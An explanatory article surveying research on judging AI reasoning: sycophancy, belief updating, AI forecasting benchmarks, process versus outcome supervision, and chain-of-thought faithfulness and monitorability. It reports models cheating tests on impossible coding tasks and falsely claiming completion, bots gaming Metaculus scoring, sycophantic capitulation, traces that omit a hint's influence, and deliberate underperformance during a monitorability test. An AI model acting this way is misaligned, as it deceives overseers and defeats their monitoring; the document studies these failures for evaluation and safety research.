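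Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured whether four small open models gave in to a user's pushback and whether they corrected their mistakes when given evidence. When a model had answered correctly, a simulated user proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer.

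Three of the models gave up between 50% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. With the reference note, the four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the contents of the note as a personal opinion, the models corrected only 40% to 56%.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers by 33 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, by 54 points when it received the reference note and by 49 when the user presented the same content as an opinion. The model had become less likely to change its answers in general, but the training would have looked like a success to someone who measured only sycophancy.

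The side effect was common but not universal. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training made Llama both less sycophantic and better at correcting itself. Training for both goals at once removed the side effect on the fact-checking questions. But across all the models and question sets, this joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without changing the other.

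Ma and colleagues' test treats a user's disagreement as worthless, but in practice it may carry some information. Suppose users dispute 10% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A dispute is then four times as likely when the answer is wrong, so a model that was 95% confident should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 83%. The test recorded only whether the answer changed, so it could not detect this drop in confidence.

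*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy by comparing the belief a model states after receiving new information with the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the model's other stated probabilities. This method doesn't count it as sycophancy when a model gives a user's opinion reasonable weight. But a model that greatly overestimates how often users are right could constantly defer to them and still be consistent with its own probabilities.

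### Equal beliefs that respond differently

All these tests compare beliefs before and after a piece of evidence. But two identical beliefs can call for different responses to the same new evidence, because one may already rest on much more evidence than the other.

Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both give a 50% chance of heads. If the next toss lands heads, the first person's estimate should rise to 60% and the second's to 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief, and measures the belief's resistance to change as an equivalent number of new observations.

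To find that number, they gave nine open models evidence about a coin, added 16 new tosses and calculated how much the old and new evidence each influenced the final answer:

resistance = number of new tosses × influence of old evidence ÷ influence of new evidence

For a perfect reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old evidence has four times the influence of the new. The resistance is then 16 × 4 = 64, which equals the number of old tosses.

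The models received the old evidence either as a full list of tosses or as a summary that gave the number of heads and tails. A perfect reasoner would treat these alike. The models gave 64 tosses the weight that between 20 and 53 tosses should have when they were listed, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. In five of the six models that the researchers studied most closely, even when a list and a summary produced the same current estimate, the estimates differed after the same new tosses were added.

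The fault largely disappeared when the models first wrote down the number of heads and tails in their reasoning. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But the models also followed the written count when it was wrong, so a counting mistake carried over into the answer.

Research agents often replace long records with short notes. If the drug assistant records only "70% chance of approval", it can't tell from its notes whether that figure rests on one small trial or ten large ones, so it may revise the figure too much or too little after the next result. The stated probability is 70% both before and after the assistant shortens its records, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem. A checker would have to give the assistant the same new evidence twice, once with the full records and once with the short notes, and compare how much the probability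 changes.

### When the proper weight is in dispute

Everyone can agree on how much 16 coin tosses should count as evidence, but experts may disagree about how much a failed drug trial should. In the earlier example, the assistant's confidence should drop from 70% to either 44% or 19%, depending on which expert's likelihood ratio is right. If it drops to 30%, the assistant has overreacted according to one expert and underreacted according to the other.

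Even EDB-Bio depends on expert opinion for some of its measures. Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, and Igoe and colleagues tested whether models updated more on the more relevant kinds. Agreement was weak, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for the version of Ibis0 that followed the ranking most closely. On genetic variants, all the models gave more weight than the experts to other effects of the same variant. Igoe and colleagues accept that the experts' ranking may be wrong.

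The withheld results also depend on conventions. A drug counts as lowering a gene's activity only if the measured drop is statistically significant and at least 29%. If the drop is 25%, the hypothesis counts as unsupported, even though the drug may well have lowered the gene's activity. A model can weigh the biological evidence sensibly and still lose points for misjudging whether the result would reach the threshold.

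The slope β is less open to such disputes, since results determine how much the updates should have counted. But estimating it requires thousands of similar cases, and it is an average, so a model could have a β of 1 while giving too much weight to small studies and too little to large ones.

For the drug, a checker could look up how often the FDA has approved drugs after a failed late-stage trial. The answer would depend on which past drugs count as similar, and that is another expert judgement. Many earlier decisions also predate the one-trial default, so the figure may be out of date.

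## Judging by results, and questions where no result arrives

Two experts who disagree about how much a failed trial should count can still agree on which of two forecasters did better, once the FDA has ruled on enough drugs to score the forecasters' probabilities. If people only need to know which forecaster did better, most of the process checks described so far are unnecessary.

### The case for results alone

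Suppose one assistant supports its forecasts with accurate citations and careful arguments, and gets a Brier score of 0.20 on 500 drug decisions. Another explains itself in ways that no pharmacologist can follow, but gets a better score, 0.15. Someone who has to bet on the next drug should rely on the second, because a gap that large over so many decisions is unlikely to be luck.

Judging forecasters by their results doesn't require a theory of good reasoning, and relying on one might have led to the wrong choice. In the tests on biological hypotheses, a checker who selected for consistency would have rejected the best forecaster. A proper scoring rule also rewards honest probabilities, so the checker doesn't need to ask whether a forecaster is sincere.

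This argument has become stronger as AI forecasters have improved. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular tournaments between people and AI systems, which it calls bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, had three days to answer each of 99 questions, such as the average US petrol price in April. The ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions answered in the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the two. If an event happened, the bot team's score was

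score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened, a bot team at 57% would score about −20 and one at 69.8% would score about −0.3. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
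|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is too small to show which team is better. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, about the difference in score between forecasting 66% and 70% for an event that happens. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

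ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), shows similar results. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville withdrew an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites a Metaculus competition open to people in which AI agents held five of the top ten places.

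Some supporters point to money instead of scores. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recounts meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If every bet had been at a fair price, at most one bettor in 57,000 would do this well by luck. The result is strong evidence of skill if someone picked the bettor in advance, but much weaker evidence if the story spread because this was the most successful of a great many attempts.

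### What a good score leaves out

A forecaster can earn a good score by copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the benchmark shows the AI systems the current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the market price on market questions. None of the forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten it.

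Someone who wants a number for a question that already has a market may not care whether the system copied the market's price. But a system that depends on prices will have nothing to copy when it meets a question without one. Its score doesn't show this dependence, though a log of what it read might.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, also objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from them and that this becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem by recruiting people each season. In July, Good Judgment cited those tournaments as showing professionals ahead "by a large margin", but the two 2026 seasons no longer support that claim.

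Testing a model on questions with known outcomes causes a different problem, because information about the outcomes often leaks into the research the model does before answering. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, cautions against trusting papers that claim superiority based on such questions.

### Results that come late, mislead or never arrive

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) makes the best-known argument against relying on results. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote it for Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit, and it is mainly about how to train AI systems. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole to produce good final results. For a process-based system, they divide the task into steps that people understand, then supervise each one.

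An outcome-based business adviser, for example, would learn from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires. A process-based one would learn to imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a human supervisor who had examined them thoroughly with AI tools.

Their first objection to judging by outcomes is that the most important ones arrive too late, such as the long-term effects of vaccines, government policy and research on AI safety. Forecasting benchmarks have the same limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion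 Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions it could by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well. These results give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts when they disagree about later decades.

People can also game scores. Some Metaculus questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but the scoring system allowed decimals. Bot makers raised their scores by putting all their probability on the whole numbers, which people using the website's controls couldn't easily do. The higher scores didn't reflect better knowledge of aircraft deliveries, so Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

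Stuhlmüller and Byun expect more capable systems to find more harmful shortcuts, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting the institutions that measure success. A drug assistant rewarded only for accurate forecasts could increase its reward by influencing the FDA's decision.

And some questions never produce a result. If a government adopts one policy, nobody observes what the alternative would have done.

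Stuhlmüller and Byun reply that people already trust many conclusions because of how others reached them. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by the layers of sediment around them, with no independent record of when people made them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. To learn whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a careful reader would search for studies, discard those with serious flaws or with participants unlike that person, and combine the rest.

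But much of the trust in these methods comes from cases where results could be checked. Engineers test components before launch, and scientists can try a dating method on material whose age they know. Without such a record, people could judge a process only by whether its steps looked reasonable. The examples therefore support using process checks where results are missing, as long as someone has tested the process where results exist.

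Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that outcome-based systems tend to win. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones and performed much better. They hope a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that improve its results but make its parts harder to understand. One reader objected that operators under pressure to improve results would have no reason to build in such a rule. Events have mostly supported the objection, since developers now typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers.

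### Judging the answer or judging its source

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides evaluation differently. Output-focused evaluation examines what a process produced, and process-focused evaluation examines what produced it, including the AI and how developers made it. Someone evaluating a string theory textbook could read the chapters and try to understand the claims, which is output-focused, or ask about the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused.

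By this definition, checking every step of a written argument is output-focused, because the argument is part of the AI's output. In the sense used in earlier sections, the same check is a process check, because it doesn't wait for the outcome. People who disagree about "process" may therefore be using the word in different senses.

Carlsmith's division matters because the same text can be good evidence from one source and poor evidence from another. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob seems incapable of inventing such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily invent it, so the detective would learn much less from it. Consistency checks likewise become less informative as models get better at making their answers match.

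When evaluators can't judge an AI's output, Carlsmith suggests studying how the AI generalises. Suppose physics problems come in three levels of difficulty and evaluators can grade only the two easiest. They can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the second. Success at the second level is some evidence of how the model will do at the hardest, unless it behaves differently when people can check its work.

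He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, where evaluators can't use experiments or formal proofs when they need a verdict and have to rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy, speculation about the distant future and some political debates. He defines the category by how people can evaluate the work, not by how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions, and often still disagree after long debate.

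*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) applies this worry to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It argues that AI agents doing this research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

Some necessary tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a powerful one. Agents trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep making the ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

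In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. An error in a safety assessment could come to light through the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with errors that people did catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models can mislead evaluators on hard tasks. They can't show how many errors go unnoticed, and probably only a test in which someone already knows the answer could.

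### Whether good process scores go with right answers

Process scores can stand in for missing results only if they correlate with accuracy on questions that someone can check. Coherence and the Martingale Score both had some correlation with forecasting accuracy in the studies described earlier. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared a wider range of measures.

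The researchers define truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge what it absorbed in training. They imagine asking a language model in 1543, trained mostly on church texts, about Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that rejects the claim because the Pope does may be honest, but it isn't seeking the truth. A better model would treat astronomical observations as more reliable than the Pope's opinion and check how well the theory predicts new ones.

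Since they found success hard to define, the researchers listed seven failures and tried to measure each:

| Failure | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | LLM judge based on debate | Correlation of 0.595 with human ratings |
| Putting acceptability ahead of the evidence | Same judge | Same correlation |
| Repeating common wisdom | Same judge | Same correlation |
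| Confirmation bias | How well prior beliefs predict changes of belief | More bias went with worse forecasts |
| Sycophancy during reasoning | Effect of a user's unexplained support for a false answer | Reasoning became worse and mentioned fewer opposing points |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability | Strong correlation with LMArena ratings |
| Claims too vague to predict anything | Whether an answer helps another model predict outside facts | No correlation with LMArena ratings |

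The debate-based judge was the best of about a dozen designs, and the researchers calibrated it on three examples that people had labelled. Its correlation of 0.595 is close to the agreement between two panels of human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, which the study prints as 5.8, presumably meaning 0.58. So the judge may agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. But people can share a mistaken idea of what a deep answer looks like, and the researchers don't know whether the correlation would hold if developers trained models to score well with the judge.

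Mutual predictability measures how well a separate model can predict an assistant's answer to one question from the assistant's answers to others. If an assistant argues in several answers that animal suffering matters greatly, then calls factory farming morally trivial, the last answer will be hard to predict. The researchers reason that a more predictable set of beliefs is more consistent, and that consistent beliefs are more likely to be correct.

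They tested this against LMArena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The correlation was strong even after they accounted for the questions and for the length and style of the answers. It was strongest when the predicting model had only its initial training on text. Among predictors trained as chat assistants, larger models gave weaker correlations, perhaps because they had learned more about style than about truth.

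That explanation also casts doubt on using LMArena ratings as the standard of comparison. The ratings record what people prefer, so a measure may match them because it tracks popularity, or differ from them even though it tracks truth.

This matters most for the failed test of predictive content, the only one of the seven measures that tried to connect answers on open questions with facts about the world, such as the results of web searches. A useful answer should have made those facts easier for another model to predict. But different predicting models gave conflicting scores, which is a more serious problem than the lack of correlation with LMArena. The researchers suspect that superficial associations between words affected the scores much more than any real information did.

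*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method, peer prediction, which scores answers without an answer key by how well they predict one another. Training on peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness lost by an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful, even though the model that calculated the reward was about sixty times smaller. The method became harder to deceive as the gap in ability between the models widened, which is encouraging for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. It is still unknown whether this would hold for philosophical answers, where many models might make the same mistake.

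### Training on a measure

In the truth-seeking study, training a model to avoid one of the seven failures usually didn't reduce the others, though it should have if they had a common cause. Training on one measure was useless or harmful about half the time when the researchers tested outside the training conditions. No training setup in this comparison improved accuracy on forecasting questions.

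They found two clear cases of transfer, each within one kind of question. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accuracy on forecasts made forecasts more consistent. The results fit a suggestion by He and colleagues that truth-seeking may not be a single quantity that developers can optimise.

One process measure did better. The researchers listed the considerations in answers written by people, then rewarded a model for the share of them it mentioned. The reward didn't penalise other points or a different conclusion, so the model could learn from mediocre answers without copying their mistakes. The trained model improved greatly on different subjects and different measures, mainly because it could use much longer reasoning. It got better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at weighing them.

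When the researchers trained a model directly on results, rewarding it for its Brier score on real events, its forecasts improved more than when it imitated examples. It became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, whereas imitation made its calibration worse. These gains show that results are a good training signal for forecasting, but not that any process measure tracks the truth, because the reward didn't include a process measure.

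Brier training also made the model somewhat less likely to put acceptability ahead of evidence. But training a model first to list considerations and then to forecast worked poorly, although the two skills seem complementary.

### What a pass can mean without an answer

The FDA's decision settles the question of whether it will approve a drug, but results can only partly answer whether it should approve drugs on the strength of one trial. Researchers can count how many of those drugs later turn out to be useless or harmful, but they can't determine from that count how many failures are acceptable in exchange for earlier treatment.

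One assistant might give most weight to patients who can't wait for a new drug, and another to patients whom a bad drug would harm. Both could cite their sources accurately, avoid contradictions, deal with every serious objection and resist pressure from the user, yet recommend opposite policies. In ethics or philosophy, these checks can therefore show that an answer is free of certain faults, which is useful when many answers have them, but we can't use them to choose among the answers that pass.

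*Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that when evaluators can't measure truth, any standard they set measures credibility instead, so the most efficient way to meet it may be to sound credible. One proposal in the discussion of *Truthful AI* is to penalise only overconfidence on unsettled questions. A model could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, and that many people disagree, but it could not state flatly that they have no effect. A critic replied that people also disagree about which questions are unsettled, so someone would have to decide, for example, whether an assistant must hedge a statement about vaccine safety.

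Strategy is easier to check, because a plan usually depends on predictions. If an assistant advises a company to run another trial, the company can later score the assistant's forecasts of how many patients would enrol and how long the trial would take. A good record on those forecasts supports the advice, although nobody will learn what would have happened without the trial.

The available evidence gives little reason to think that a model that forecasts well also reasons well about questions without answers. In the truth-seeking study, instructions that made models better forecasters were no more likely than others to make them better at judging academic papers (the correlation was zero). However, the instructions changed forecasting accuracy only slightly, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.215 to 0.235, so a real connection would have been hard to detect.

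Skill may not carry over between closer subjects either. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared people with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 100 advances in AI research. Given the same evidence, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. A good overall forecasting record can also hide weak areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

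When a question has no checkable answer, checkers can get some evidence about their methods by testing them on similar questions that do. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving people outside a field a research problem that experts solved after the model's training ended, and seeing whether the model helps them reach the known solution. Carlsmith suggests simulating a small society, so that predictions about its future or its policies can be checked. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether a checking method helps people find them. That would only measure how well the method detects mistakes that somebody already understands, and the mistakes that matter most in philosophy may be ones that nobody has recognised.

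## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

When no result will ever show whether an answer was right, a checker has little to examine except the reasoning, and the reasoning trace is the easiest record of it to read. But checking the trace is a check on the model's reasoning only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer. Suppose the drug assistant chose 70% because the user sounded hopeful, then wrote a paragraph about two trials. A checker could verify every step of that paragraph without learning why the assistant chose 70%.

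Researchers often take faithfulness for granted. According to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so. (Technical papers usually call the trace a chain of thought, or CoT.)

### Valid, complete and causal traces

Suppose the user mentions hoping for approval, and the assistant's trace uses Bayes' rule to get its 70% from the two favourable trials.

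The trace is valid if each step follows from the ones before, which is what a step grader tests. It is complete if it mentions everything that influenced the answer, including the user's hopes if they had any effect. It is causal if writing different steps would have led the assistant to a different answer.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. The pupil who crosses out the sixes in 16/64 really does get 1/4 that way, so the written working is causal but invalid. If a pupil copies 1/4 from a neighbour and then writes a correct derivation, the working is valid but did not produce the answer. The assistant's trace could be causal but incomplete if the assistant calculated the 70% from the odds as written, but chose a generous likelihood ratio to please the user without saying so.

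The text looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers change something and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Adding a hint

The most common experiment adds a hint to the question. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), the researchers start with questions that a model gets wrong. They ask each one again, adding a sentence in which the user tentatively suggests the right answer. If the model then gives that answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers search the trace for mentions of the hint, such as "hint", "suggested answer" or "the user". If they find none, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

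Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A and justified that choice in their traces without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

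*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes how much Turpin and colleagues' findings prove. The findings show that the question can affect the answer without going through the trace, so the trace is not the only cause of the answer, but it may still be one.

The models in that study had not been trained to reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two that had, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the traces more faithful at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

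Newer measurements are higher, but they depend on the method used to judge whether a trace acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 69.7% faithfulness across a set of reasoning models when Claude Sonnet judged the traces, and 82.6% when a program searched for key phrases with help from a smaller model. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Both methods ranked the models in much the same order, so such tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a particular model leaves out a cause of its answer.

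Whether a trace mentions a hint also depends on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) covers 15 models from eight families, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers put the same sentence, expressing a preference, either in the user's message or in the results of a tool the model had called. In all 15 models, traces were more likely to report a decision to act on the preference when it came from the user. They were also more likely to do so when the preference was explicit than when it was implied. This makes research agents harder to check, because most of what they read comes from tools. If a web page slants an agent's conclusion, the trace is less likely to mention it than if the user had written the same words.

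### Asking the question both ways round

Hints are artificial, so a checker may want to test ordinary questions. One way is to ask a question and its reverse in separate conversations, such as "Is drug A more likely to be approved than drug B?" and "Is drug B more likely to be approved than drug A?"

A model that answers yes to both questions has contradicted itself. A consistency check would catch that, but the traces can show more. Suppose the first trace favours drug A because its trial was larger, while the second calls size unimportant and favours drug B because its trial was better designed. Each argument is reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was already inclined to answer yes and chose its reasons to fit.

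A single pair proves little, because a model that rates the drugs about equally may answer differently from one attempt to the next. The checker has to ask each version many times and see whether the model consistently answers yes to both. The test also misses any bias that affects both versions equally, such as a preference for the better-known company, because the model would then pick the same drug each time.

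### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes of an answer that the trace leaves out. To find out whether the trace itself is a cause, they let the model write a full trace, cut it off after a certain step, and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same wherever they cut, the model probably didn't need the rest of the text. They can also insert a mistake and see whether it carries through to the answer.

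Lanham and colleagues (2023) did both in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the traces also seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models.

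Some parts of a trace may have little effect on a model's answer even when other parts affect it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace at which the answer becomes fixed. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the text before that point, the small open model gpt-oss-20b kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the text after it. The later text often included passages in which the model appeared to doubt or recheck its answer, but these had almost no effect. So a checker shouldn't credit a model with checking its work just because the trace contains the words "let me double-check".

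These experiments can make the written reasoning look more or less important than it was. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished trace may simply copy the answer, which many traces state near the end. Suppose a model works out 4 × 28 = 112, adds 15 and writes "the answer is 127". If a researcher changes 112 to 122 but leaves the last sentence alone, the model may still answer 127. The multiplication would then look irrelevant, although the model needed it to get to 127. The test measures how a model uses a finished trace, which may differ from how it used the text while writing it.

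Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (ACL 2026) that a text can serve as a record of reasoning only if the model's underlying belief changes along with it. A model that doesn't know the answer might fail a test of this through ignorance, so they designed multiple-choice questions in which any option the model picks is correct. The test then checks only whether the model's belief before the text continues agrees with its belief afterwards.

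Increasing model size alone did not improve the agreement between a model's text and its beliefs. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models made more logical errors. A model's text can therefore follow its beliefs closely and still be badly argued, just as the pupil's working produced the answer but was invalid.

### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

Hints may be an unfair test of reasoning traces, because following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. A reader made this objection in a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and added that a long chain of dependent steps is different because the model has to write some of them down to complete the task.

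The evidence mostly supports the objection. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task. Across eight open models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that steps that contributed nothing to the answer were a measurable problem on questions with simple answers, but not on two sets of questions that required heavy computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes another study, which found that answers depended more on the trace on harder problems and in models trained to reason.

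But while a model may need to write down a long calculation, it doesn't need to write down where the inputs came from. In the drug forecast, the trace might include the assistant's odds of 7 to 3 and its likelihood ratio of one third, and multiplying them might really produce the 44%. The one third could still be a quick guess, made in a single computation and influenced by what the user wanted to hear. The trace is therefore most reliable for the arithmetic, which is the easiest part of the forecast to check anyway.

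Models also need written reasoning for fewer problems than before. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that take a student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better initial training on text and to some changes in network design. Both are ordinary ways of making a model more capable, so the trend is likely to continue.

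### Whether a reader can learn what matters

A trace can be useful without being complete. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a reader who knows this can still follow the working. A complete trace can also be useless to a particular reader, for example if it is in French and the reader doesn't know French. Researchers at OpenAI use these examples to argue that developers should measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is given to read.

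In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe three ways to test this. Each needs a case where the researchers already know the fact the monitor has to find.

- An intervention test is a hint test with a monitor. The researchers run a model with and without the hint, establish that the hint changed its behaviour, and ask the monitor whether the hint had any influence. They tell the monitor that there was a hint in both cases, so it can judge only by what the model wrote.
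- A process test uses problems that have few possible solutions. If a mathematics problem can only be solved with one of a few theorems and the model gets it right, the monitor should find one of them in the trace.
- An outcome-property test uses results that give away how the model must have behaved. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

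The score is

monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Most of the leading models of late 2025 were fairly easy to monitor by this standard. Longer traces generally gave better scores. A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that read only the model's actions and final answer, so the trace adds information that a log of actions lacks. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low scores on a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user. That kind of adjustment is close to what a checker would most want to detect in the hopeful user's drug forecast.

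The researchers also asked models afterwards whether they had used the hint. This helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the reply and not the new trace that came before it. The models disclosed more in their traces than in their replies to the user.

Chance can distort intervention tests. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 10 of 30 attempts without the intervention and 13 of 30 with it. The difference may be luck, but a researcher who treats it as a real effect will count it as a failure when the monitor finds no cause in the traces. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run to this problem. The test gave models a reason to answer badly on purpose. The models stopped doing so as training went on, and the remaining differences were mostly noise. The researchers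 now use 18 of the 30 attempts to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and calculate the score from the other 12.

Guan and colleagues designed these tests mainly to catch misbehaviour. A high score means a monitor can answer one particular question about a model, but it doesn't establish that the trace contains the model's reasons. The process test comes closest to checking reasoning, since it connects a right answer to a step the model must have taken. But it requires experts to list every valid route to the answer, which they can do for some mathematics problems but not for a forecast.

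### Evidence from inside the network

All of these methods rely on what a model writes. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look there for what caused an answer, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the written reasoning being accurate or complete.

A common tool is the probe, a simple statistical classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's activity. To build one for hints, researchers run a model on many questions, record the activity at a chosen point, and label each run by whether the hint changed the answer. They train the classifier to predict the label from the activity, then test it on runs it has not seen.

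*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested probes at two points. Before the model had written any of its trace, a probe could predict whether it would use the hint, about as accurately as a language model that read the whole trace. Once the trace was finished, a probe did better than that reader. The network therefore held information about the cause of the answer from the start, and some of it either never appeared in the text or appeared in a form that the reader missed.

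For the drug assistant, a developer could train a probe on cases where a user's hopes are known to have changed a forecast, then apply it to a forecast whose trace mentions only trials. If the probe indicated that the user's hopes had influenced the forecast, the developer would have a reason to distrust the trace, even if its argument was good.

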